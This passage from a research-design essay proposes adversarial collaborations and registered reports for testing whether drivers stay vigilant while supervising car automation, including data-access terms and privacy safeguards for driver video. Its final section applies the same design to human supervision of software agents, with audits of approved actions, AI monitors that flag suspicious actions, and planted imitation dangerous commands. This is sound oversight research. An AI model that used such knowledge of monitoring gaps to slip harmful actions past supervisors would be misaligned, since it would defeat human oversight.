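Workspace theory predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when an image disappeared, and the Cogitate researchers mostly did not find one. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised while the person saw the image, and they did not find that either. Cogitate therefore produced clear evidence against important predictions of both theories, but it did not decide between them. Ferrante and colleagues point out that supporters could keep the core of a theory and revise its claims about the brain. According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, the consortium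 declined to give a verdict, and supporters of workspace theory published their own interpretation of the data.

A driving study should be easier, because the two sides disagree about something researchers can count. It could also borrow Cogitate's way of handling negative results. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* notes that insensitive equipment was unlikely to explain the missing burst of activity, since the same prefrontal sites responded strongly when the image appeared. The MIT study had no comparable check. Researchers could provide one by asking some volunteers to read messages at set times while driving on a closed road. If the coders did not find more missed hazards among these drivers, readers should not trust a low count among ordinary drivers.

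The collaborators might include researchers who developed the idea of functional vigilance and researchers who have found a vigilance decrement in simulators. They would agree on the definitions and predictions, and a neutral team would then run the study. That team could use its first 50 drivers to settle any problems with the coding and leave those drivers out of the final result.

Publication should not depend on the outcome. In a registered report, a journal reviews the question and methods before the researchers collect data, and commits to publishing the paper if they follow the plan. This would prevent the selective publication that Oostrom found in drug trials. Cogitate did something similar by publishing *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) two years before the main results.

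Several teams should also analyse the same data. Two analyses of the same Utah drives reached different conclusions about reaction time. With ten teams, readers could see how much the answer depends on the analysts' choices. Each team would write its code using data in which the labels for weeks with and without automation were scrambled, and would receive the real labels only after submitting the code. The registered analysis would still provide the main result, so that nobody could choose the result they preferred afterwards.

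Another consciousness project has adopted much of this. In *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot*, the supporters of each theory register their predictions, and an agreed statistical method scores those predictions against the results. The original laboratories, the replication laboratories and the theories' supporters all check the analyses.

### Company data and driver video

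The study of missed hazards would need little from a carmaker, and a company could not stop it by refusing to take part. Wang and Zhou obtained speed, pedal and steering data from openpilot equipment, even while the car's own system was driving. The equipment can't record some things, such as which vehicle the factory system was following, and some signals vary between models.

The crash trial would need the company's records, and the contract should set the terms before anyone sees a result. The company could check a draft for factual errors and trade secrets within, say, 30 days, but it could not veto or delay publication. It would report the mileage and crashes of every car in the trial and mark any gaps in the data, so that nobody would have to sue to find those gaps, as Whitfield did over Autosteer. If the company pulled out, the researchers could publish what they had and say that it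 had pulled out.

An independent body should hold a copy of the data so that critics and supporters can use it on the same terms. Fridman and colleagues write that in the MIT programme, the right to use the data comes with full membership of the consortium.

Driver video raises harder problems because it shows people's faces, and researchers who blur the eyes can no longer tell where the driver is looking. MIT got written consent from its drivers and put labels on the windows to warn passengers and others who had not agreed to take part. Its cameras also had microphones. Researchers studying attention don't need sound and could turn the microphones off, and they could use software to blur everyone except the driver.

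Outside teams could watch the video in a secure facility but not take copies away. The public release would leave out locations and contain only coded data, such as the time of each hazard, the direction of the driver's gaze and the software version. This limits what the public can check, which is another reason to give independent coders access to the video.

Participants should be able to delete the recording of a trip, but they may be more likely to delete one in which they were on the phone. The researchers should therefore publish how many trips participants deleted in each condition. They should also tell participants beforehand whether the police, an insurer or a court could demand the video after a crash.

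### What would count against each side

Both sides would agree on what the main results would mean before the study began. If 200 drivers used automation for 70% of the hazards, and it doubled their miss rate from 1% to 2%, the miss rates in the two kinds of week would differ by 0.7 percentage points. If there were no difference, the 95% interval would extend about 0.4 points on either side of the estimate, so the study would have a good chance of ruling out a doubling.

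| Result | Claim it would count against |
|---|---|
| The interval for extra missed hazards is entirely above zero | People supervise as well as they drive |
| The interval is entirely below 0.7 points | Supervisors miss at least twice as many hazards |
| The interval includes both zero and 0.7 points | Neither claim, because the study was too small |
| Drivers look at hazards equally often, but supervisors hit the track obstacle more often | A camera that checks the driver's eyes is a sufficient safeguard |
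| Missed hazards increase over the months, or after updates that make the car more reliable | Experience with the system keeps drivers watchful |
| Missed hazards do not increase by more than an agreed margin | Drivers become complacent within six months |

Both sides should also accept that a lower crash rate would not show that drivers stay attentive, or more missed hazards that the system is dangerous overall.

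Each side should list its objections to the design in advance. Those who trust the automation may say that the software was out of date, and those who distrust it may say that the volunteers were unusually careful. Both objections could be reasonable, but they deserve less weight from someone who raises them only after seeing unfavorable results.

### The same design for software agents

Much of this design would work for people who supervise software agents. Experts would take a random sample of the actions an agent proposed and look for harmful ones, without knowing whether the supervisor had approved them. The primary outcome would be the share of harmful actions that the supervisor let through. Supervisors would approve actions manually in some weeks and use an automated check in others, in random order, and the researchers would log the agent's version. To judge whether using an agent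 leads to more errors overall, they would also need weeks in which people did similar work by hand.

The difficulty is finding enough errors. To distinguish supervisors who catch 40% of harmful actions from those who catch 55%, a study needs about 170 harmful actions in each condition, and more if the actions are not independent. If 5 actions in 1,000 were harmful, experts would have to examine about 34,000 actions per condition. Another AI model could flag suspicious actions for the experts, but they would still need to check a random sample of the rest, or they would overlook the errors that both the model and the supervisor missed.

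Planting errors, as existing experiments do, would reduce the work, but the errors would have to be rare. Planting one harmless imitation of a dangerous command in every few hundred requests, over several months of a person's own work, would be closer to ordinary use. Participants would have to agree beforehand to the possibility of planted commands, and the system would have to block each one even if they approved it.
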